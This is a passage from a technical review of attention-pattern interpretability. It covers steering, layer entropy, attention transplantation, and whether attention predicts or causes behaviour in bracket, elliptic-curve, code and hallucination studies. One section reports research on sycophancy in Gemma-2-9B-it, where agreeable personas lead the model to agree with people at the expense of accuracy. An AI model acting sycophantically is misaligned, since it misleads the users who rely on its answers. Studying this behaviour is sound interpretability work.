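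They argue that function tokens help through the information in their vectors, not through the attention they receive. But the vector at a comma can affect later positions only if those positions attend to it, so the two explanations aren't alternatives. Extra attention may fail to help because the model already gets all the information it can use from these tokens. Testing whether the existing attention matters would require reducing it, as attention knockout does.

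The experiment also can't show that individual heads' attention patterns have no effect. Suppose a previous-token head gives 0.90 of its attention to a content word and the rest to function tokens. A δ of 2 reduces that share to 0.55, which could disrupt any induction head that relies on the previous-token head. A benefit in one head and damage in another could then cancel out. The check also covered only a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are for much longer distances. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge both limitations.

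A uniform bias can change behaviour when it targets other tokens. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, added a constant to the scores of instruction tokens in every head and layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Across 15 tasks, this matched or outperformed the other steering methods they tested. They also warn that too strong a bias makes the model neglect the rest of the prompt. Instructions often conflict with other text, so giving them more weight can change which one the model follows. It is less clear what a model would gain from attending more to words like "of" and "the".

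Steering fewer heads doesn't necessarily work better. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) steered attention towards instructions in one head or one layer at a time. The results varied widely and were mostly worse than with no steering.

### Entropy from layer to layer

Averaging attention over all layers hides large differences between them. Dangal and Shakya measured how spread out attention is in each layer using entropy:

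$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

Entropy $H$ is 0 when one position has all the weight and $\ln n$ when $n$ positions share it equally, so $e^H$ is the number of equally weighted positions that would have the same entropy.

| Model | Layer | Entropy in nats | Equivalent number of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 3.91 | 50 |
| OPT-1.3B | 23 | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
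| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 2.25 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14 | 1.02 | 2.8 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 (last) | 2.32 | 10.2 |

OPT's attention becomes steadily more focused from layer to layer. Llama-3.2-1B alternates between focused and diffuse layers, while GPT-2's attention fluctuates and ends diffuse. The common simplification that early layers attend locally and late layers attend broadly doesn't describe these models as a group, and OPT shows nearly the reverse.

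Other measurements also contradict the simple picture. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) found that attention in a one-billion-parameter Llama model was most diffuse in layer 1, had high entropy again in layers 7 to 10, and was more focused in some middle and later layers. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) reports that in three open models, across 11 tasks, entropy falls sharply in the early layers, rises and falls in the middle, then rises again before a final drop.

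Entropy doesn't measure distance, though. A head has an entropy of 0 whether it puts all its weight on the previous token or on an attention sink hundreds of tokens away. OPT's focused late layers could therefore be attending to nearby words, to a sink or to something else.

Averaging entropy over heads also hides differences between them. If one head attends to a single token and another spreads its weight evenly over 100, their average entropy is 2.30 nats. Two heads that each spread their weight evenly over 10 tokens have the same average. GPT-2's last layer could resemble either case.

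### A large shift with little effect

A change in attention may not matter, even when heads are examined separately. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with people at the expense of accuracy. They gave 948 situations involving social pressure to Gemma-2-9B-it and, for each one, told it to act as a neutral person or as one of three agreeable types, such as someone who avoids conflict.

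Of the 96 heads the researchers examined, head 12 in layer 26 changed its attention most under all three agreeable personas. They report that removing it barely changed the model's output, but they give no separate figure for this head. They conclude that the shift in attention results from information already in the residual stream and does not cause the sycophantic answer.

That is plausible, and some of the shift may come from the wording, since the personas' different descriptions give the head different tokens to attend to. But self-repair may also hide part of the head's effect. When Jain and colleagues removed six of the most important heads together, the effect was only 17% to 24% of the sum of their separate effects.

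They also report the reverse case: head 7 in layer 30 had the highest score for sycophancy-specific effects, but it didn't stand out on any of their six measures of head activity, most of which are based on attention. The score is the effect of replacing the head's output with zero, divided by the effect of replacing it with an average. A high ratio means that the average does much less damage than zero, but they take it to mean that the average can't stand in for the head. This head is therefore weak evidence that attention patterns miss the heads specific to sycophancy.

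Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch at the level of whole layers in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They compared four models, including GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B, before and after further training on tasks such as translation. The layers whose attention changed most generally did not have the most components important to the task.

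### Transplanting attention between steps

In vision-language models, which answer questions about images, shifting attention can change the answer. In the *Beyond Visual Memory* experiment described earlier, even ideal attention made up for only part of what the intermediate reasoning steps contributed. The experiment also transplanted attention from those steps, when the models focus on a smaller part of the image than they do while answering.

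The test used questions that the models got right with the steps and wrong without them. In selected layers, the intervention gave the answer tokens the attention distribution from the removed steps. The table shows the percentage of questions that the models got right again with this intervention, with the random control, and with ideal attention, which covers the relevant part of the image.

| Model | Questions | Transplanted attention | Random locations | Ideal attention |
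|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH-SFT | 45 | 47 | 42 | 60 |
| MVH-RL | 18 | 39 | 33 | 56 |
| ILVR-Stage1 | 78 | 36 | 33 | 49 |

The transplanted attention recovered answers, but it wasn't reliably better than random locations. The differences were 3 to 6 points, and every confidence interval included zero.

The recovery rates also have to be compared with guessing. Every question in the test starts with a wrong answer, so changing an answer can't lower the score. On a question with four options, a random pick from the other three would be right a third of the time, which is about the rate the random locations achieved. *Beyond Visual Memory* doesn't report how many correct answers the same interventions would spoil. Ideal attention recovered 16 to 23 points more than random locations, which is better evidence that the location matters.

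*Tinted Frames* (2026) found that the wording of a question can distort a model's attention to an image, and that correcting the attention recovers accuracy. Changing where the model attended helped on all the tasks, while changing the total attention to the image helped mainly on tasks that depend on locating things in it.

### Moving the attention of selected heads

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) provides stronger evidence because it targets particular heads and compares them with matched controls. The task was to match a marked point or shape in one image to one of four options in another. Zhang scored heads by how strongly they attended from each option to its counterpart in the first image, and used blocking to decide how many to keep. This gave 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B.

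Zhang then kept each head's total attention to the first image fixed, but spread it evenly across the image's tokens or shuffled it among them. One control used random heads from the same layers, and the other used heads that attended equally strongly to the first image. The table shows accuracy and its drop in percentage points.

| Model and task | Normal accuracy | Drop when even | Drop when shuffled | Largest drop for any control set |
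|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identical shapes | 41.2 | 17.2 | 18.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen, same scene | 76.2 | 32.2 | 31.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen, different objects of one kind | 46.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| InternVL, identical shapes | 48.6 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 6.8 |
| InternVL, same scene | 53.6 | 16.8 | 14.6 | 4.2 |
| InternVL, different objects of one kind | 34.8 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

Guessing would score 25%, so Qwen lost nearly all of its advantage over chance on identical shapes. This directly supports the mechanism claim, because the intervention changed only the distribution of attention, and the same change to equally active heads had much less effect. But the intervention had almost no effect when the task was to match parts of different objects, such as two birds. The models don't yet use these heads much for that task, so whether an attention pattern matters depends on the task as well as the head.

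Training Qwen and InternVL on the different-object task raised their accuracy by about 35 and 37 points. Zhang copied only the selected heads' attention weights from the trained models into the originals, leaving the value vectors unchanged. Across several training runs, this recovered 21% to 51% of the improvement, while copying the weights of random heads recovered almost none. Just sharpening the original heads' attention didn't help, so the improvement depended on where they attended.

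These experiments differ from the function-token test in which heads they change and where they move the attention. Zhang changed heads already known to compare the images, and the attention moved in those heads carried information needed for the answer. Dangal and Shakya pushed the attention of every head towards tokens chosen by grammatical category, whether or not those tokens were useful to that head or to the prediction. In the sycophancy experiment, the head was selected by how far its attention moved, which doesn't show whether later layers use the result.

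Swapping attention weights can also have a large effect in one direction and a small one in the other. The new attention was enough to produce much of the improvement in the original models, but when Zhang put the original attention weights back into the trained models, only 2% to 17% of the improvement disappeared, because those models had other ways to get the answer.

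## Attention patterns that predict behaviour, compared with what causes it

When Zhang copied attention weights from one model into another, the answers changed, so the weights were a cause of the answers. Saying that an attention pattern predicts behaviour is a weaker claim, because a pattern can predict behaviour without causing it. Several studies have measured both prediction and causal effect in the same models.

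### Two rules for bracket strings

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false. The training data fitted two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule adds that, reading from left to right, the closing brackets must never outnumber the opening ones. If $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position $j$, and the string has $n$ brackets, the rules are

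$$\text{counting: } o(n) = c(n) \qquad\quad \text{nesting: } o(n) = c(n) \text{ and } o(j) \ge c(j) \text{ for every } j$$

Every training string satisfied both rules, equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and correct nesting, or neither, so a model could get a perfect training score using either rule. The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but broke the nesting rule. A model that only counts brackets labels "())(" true, while one that checks nesting labels it false.

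All the models were at least 99% accurate on new strings of the same type as the training strings, but their outputs on the test strings differed. None of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule. Two-layer models tended towards it, and three-layer models varied widely.

The models give their answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues examined where each head attends from that marker. They call a position a violation if the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones at that point. A head counts as hierarchical if its attention weights cleanly separate violations from other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contain both. Nearly all such heads belonged to one of two types:

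- A violation-detecting head gives more attention to the violations.
- A sign-matching head gives more attention to the violations if the last bracket is a violation, and to the other positions if it isn't.

On the test string "())(", the two types have opposite patterns.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
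| Violation-detecting head | low | low | high | low |
| Sign-matching head | high | high | low | high |

### Forecasting which rule a model follows

Li and colleagues looked for these heads using only strings of the same type as the training data, then checked how the models labelled the test strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on more than half of the test strings. The method missed 32% of the models that followed the rule this often.

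A model's design and training settings also help predict its rule. The next table compares three predictors on models not used to fit them. The scores are AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5. Weight decay is a training setting that pushes a model's parameters towards zero.

| Predictor | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
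| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers and heads, weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If similar models already exist, the settings alone predict behaviour better than attention does, but attention helps when the settings are new.

The general statistics include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last part of the string. They do not measure violations, yet they predict slightly better than the hierarchical heads. The heads' accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that Li and colleagues interpreted the heads correctly.

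### Making the attention uniform

To test whether the patterns cause the behaviour, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all the tokens available to it. Accuracy on strings of the training type fell by only 0.6% on average. On the test strings, models with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more. Replacing each head's pattern with its average gave the same result, as did changing one head at a time.

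The improvement doesn't seem to come from a general shift towards answering "false". That is the correct answer to every test string under the nesting rule, but such a shift would also have caused many errors on strings of the training type, half of which are true.

A more likely reason is that sign-matching heads attend to the wrong positions in the test strings. Only the violations show that a string breaks the rule. Because the test strings never end in a violation, the heads give the violations little weight, and less than uniform attention would. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

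If an attention pattern and a behaviour have a common cause, the pattern can predict the behaviour even while making it less likely. In an invented example, an early layer computes how deeply the brackets are nested. Later layers can use this information to answer correctly, and it can also affect where a head attends. A positive total means the model answers "true" to a badly nested string.

| | Model that tracks nesting | Model that only counts |
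|---|---|---|
| Does a head's pattern reflect nesting? | Yes | No |
| Contribution of other components | −3 | +2 |
| Contribution of the head | +1 | 0 |
| Total | −2 (false) | +2 (true) |
| Total with the head's contribution removed | −3 (false) | +2 (true) |

The pattern identifies the model that checks nesting, even though the head pushes that model towards the wrong answer.

However, the sign-matching result depends on which strings Li and colleagues used to classify the heads. The forecasts relied on heads classified on strings of the training type, and giving those heads uniform attention tended to weaken the nesting rule whichever type the model had. The opposite effect appeared only when they classified the heads on the test strings, where a quarter of the sign-matching heads had switched to favouring violations. The heads used for the forecasts may therefore have helped to produce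 the behaviour.

A second experiment shows prediction without causation more clearly. Li and colleagues studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules produce the same questions from the training sentences, but different questions from a sentence like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance."

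In 59 of the models, an early head regularly gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention. The reported precision and recall imply that about 76% of these models favoured the main-clause rule, compared with about 40% of the other 20. Making the heads' attention uniform lowered the average probability of the main auxiliary by 0.7 percentage points, and using their average patterns raised it by 0.2, but neither change was significant.

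So the pattern has some predictive value, but it isn't necessary for the behaviour. Its meaning is less certain, because the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary in every training sentence. A head that attends to the first auxiliary would meet the same definition.

### Prime positions in an elliptic-curve model

An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. Its rank is 0 if the equation has finitely many solutions in fractions and at least 1 if it has infinitely many. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained two-layer transformers to tell rank 0 curves from rank 1 curves. The models used 128 numbers per curve, called traces, which reflect how many solutions the equation has in modular arithmetic.

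The models classified each curve from a summary token that gathers information from all 128 positions, and they were about 99% accurate. The traces at prime positions determine the others (for example, the trace at 6 is the product of the traces at 2 and 3), so an efficient model should attend mostly to the primes. Across 50 trained models, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads gave prime positions more attention than composite ones.

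Konda then used activation patching on one representative model, copying the residual stream at one position from the run on a rank-0 curve into the run on a rank-1 curve. The patch effect is the share of the logit gap between the two runs that the patch closes, averaged over 200 pairs. The table compares this effect with the attention weights of one first-layer head.

| Position | Patch effect | Attention weight in one head |
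|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | under 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | under 0.01 |
| 11 | under 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 11 gets the most attention but has little effect. Position 31 has the largest effect, though it gets almost no attention. Konda concludes that attention correctly shows that primes matter but doesn't show which primes matter most.

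Other heads could account for much of the gap at position 31, because the table covers only one of the four heads in the first layer. Patching the residual stream changes the information available to every later head from that position, so a different head may pass on the information from 31. Information can also travel through other positions before it reaches the summary token. Konda reports that positions 11 and 13 get the most attention across the layers, but one head could still put a large weight on 31.

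Position 11 is harder to explain this way, because attention from other heads wouldn't remove this head's contribution, although those heads might cancel it. This head's value vector at 11 could also be short, or the traces at 11 might differ too little between the paired curves for a patch to have much effect.

Konda's own analysis of the model's neurons gives another reason not to treat the patch effects as the correct ranking. Several important neurons weight the trace at each prime $p$ almost exactly in proportion to $\log(p)/p$, as a known formula does. The weights are 0.218 for 11, 0.197 for 13 and 0.111 for 31. Traces tend to grow with the square root of $p$, so multiplying each weight by that root gives typical contributions of about 0.72, 0.71 and 0.62. A model that followed the formula should therefore rely on 11 about as much as on 13, which fits the attention weights better than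 it fits the patch effects.

The effects are also small enough that modest errors could change their order, since the ten largest add up to only 0.20. Blocking the summary token's attention to position 31 in one head at a time would show which heads use that position. Without that test, the table shows that one head's weights are a poor guide to a position's importance, but not that the model's attention as a whole is unrelated to importance.

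### Sparse and diffuse layers

Attention patterns correctly identified the important layer in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026). The study trained 45 tiny language models, each with two layers and one head per layer. The training data consisted of groups of three tokens, one representing a cause and two representing its effects, so seeing an effect helps the model predict the cause.

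In each model, one layer had sparse attention, concentrated on certain positions, and the other had diffuse attention, spread more evenly. The first layer was the sparse one in 31 models, and the second layer was in 14.

Mohammadpour and Franke took pairs of token groups that differed only in the latest token and patched an attention layer's output at that token, copying it from one run to the other. Patching the sparse layer recovered a large share of the difference in the logits, and patching the diffuse layer as well recovered no more. Patching the diffuse layer alone recovered almost none. The rest of the difference bypassed attention through the residual stream. Patching that route alone recovered 0.469 of the difference, which leaves roughly half for the sparse layer.

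The diffuse layer therefore added no information about the token that differed. It could still supply something the model needs that doesn't depend on that token, which ablating the layer could detect but patching can't.

The sparse layer's heatmap worked as a guide, but it explains less than that success might suggest, because its pattern depends only on position and is the same whichever tokens appear. The layer roughly averages the vectors of the tokens seen so far, and the evidence about the cause comes from what those vectors contain.

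Concentrated attention isn't a reliable sign of importance in larger models. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied an 18-layer transformer that predicts missing values in tables. Two of its first-layer heads had equally concentrated attention on a multiplication task, with a normalised entropy of 0.22. Ablating one had the largest effect of any head in the model, while ablating the other had almost none.

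### Predicting errors in computer code

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention patterns could predict if a model's answer was correct. They used StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. The models filled in missing parts of real Java files, such as variable names, numbers and line endings.

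The method treats each attention pattern as an image. Katzy and colleagues trained a vision model on 72 million patterns, used it to summarise each new pattern as a list of numbers, and grouped similar patterns within each head. A classifier received the group for every head and predicted whether the answer was right. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 55% to 70% across tasks, and was highest on line endings and only 55% to 60% on variable names and text strings.

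Katzy and colleagues then ranked the heads by how strongly their patterns pushed the classifier towards "correct" or "incorrect". They zeroed growing numbers of heads from each end of the ranking and compared the results with those from zeroing random heads. Each test used 1,000 answers that were originally right and 1,000 that were originally wrong.

| Heads zeroed | A few | Many |
|---|---|---|
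| Most predictive of correct answers | Small gain | Sudden collapse |
| Most predictive of wrong answers | Small gain | Sudden collapse |
| Random | Gradual decline | Gradual decline |

In the collapse, every right answer became wrong and no wrong answer became right. In the 3-billion-parameter model, this happened after 100 to 400 of the 720 heads were removed, depending on the task and which end of the ranking they were removed from. Removing as many random heads did less damage, so the most predictive heads do seem to have more influence than most. Random heads from the same layers would have made a stricter comparison.

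But the classifier didn't show what that influence was. Removing a few of the heads whose patterns were linked to correct answers helped, just as it did for heads linked to errors. If the heads linked to correct answers actually produced them, removing those heads should have hurt from the start. Katzy and colleagues suggest that removing a few heads settles a competition between circuits and that the collapse comes when the last working circuit fails, though they say this needs more research. The collapse could also happen because zeroing so many influential heads gives later layers inputs they can't handle.

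The largest gain was 271 more correct answers out of 2,000, or 13.6 percentage points, on line endings in the largest model. This probably overstates the benefit because it is the best result among many combinations of task, model and number of heads. The correct answer in this task is always a line ending, so an intervention that made the model end lines more often everywhere would look like an improvement. Right and wrong answers were also evenly split, so corrections count for more than they would in a model that is usually right.

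### When prediction is enough

Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour from attention patterns is worthwhile even when the patterns don't cause it. They point out that other sciences often rely on correlations, such as the link between red hair and tolerance to painkillers. This is reasonable when the user only needs to decide whether to trust a model or an answer. For example, an engineer choosing between bracket models could reject those without hierarchical heads, though some good models would be lost.

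*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) used attention to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements, in a single run of the model. This took about a tenth of the computation needed by leading methods that require several runs, but one of those methods was better at detecting errors when the model lacked the relevant facts. Katzy and colleagues also propose using attention to select heads for slower causal tests.

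A prediction can fail if it relies on something that only happens to accompany the behaviour. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined ReDeEP, a detector that combines attention scores with a measure of how much feed-forward layers change the prediction. ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.73 on answers from Llama-2-7B, but a rule that labelled all answers in one task, and no other answers, as hallucinations scored 0.71.

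The rule worked because 86% of the answers in that task, which involved turning structured data into prose, contained hallucinations, compared with 52% and 46% in the other two tasks. Within the data task alone, ReDeEP scored 0.40, worse than guessing. Using another model, Dubanowska and colleagues applied the detector to a different dataset with the settings tuned on this one, and it scored 0.50.

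Causal information can make predictions of a model's behaviour more reliable when the inputs change. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used the residual stream of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rather than its attention weights, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They trained a simple classifier on the vector at the prompt's last token, and another of the same kind on a part of the residual stream that interventions had shown to affect the answer.

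A third method, counterfactual simulation, copied that causal part from a new prompt into prompts the model already answered correctly. If the answers changed as the proposed mechanism implied, the method predicted that the model would get the new prompt right. The table shows AUROC for two tasks, checking whether a price falls within a range and choosing the right name.

| Method | Prices, usual format | Prices, new currency format | Names, usual | Names from another language |
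|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on last token | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Classifier on causal part | 0.955 | 0.693 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both classifiers did better than the simulation on prices until the format changed. It helped to know where the causal information is, but the classifier trained on that information still got much worse after the change. Testing whether the model used the information as expected helped more. But on a broad set of multiple-choice questions, where researchers know little about the mechanism, the simulation did no better in the usual format than the model's own confidence.

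These results are compatible with the bracket study because the two studies predicted different things. Li and colleagues predicted which rule a whole model had learned, and training determines both that rule and the head patterns. Huang and colleagues predicted whether one model would answer a particular prompt correctly, and an internal signal that predicts correct answers can stop doing so when the prompt changes.

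Attention patterns that predict behaviour are least useful for deciding how to change a model. Sign-matching heads accompany the nesting rule, but the tests with uniform attention suggest that strengthening these heads could make the model follow the rule less often. Similarly, training a model not to show a pattern linked to errors could remove the warning and leave the errors in place.
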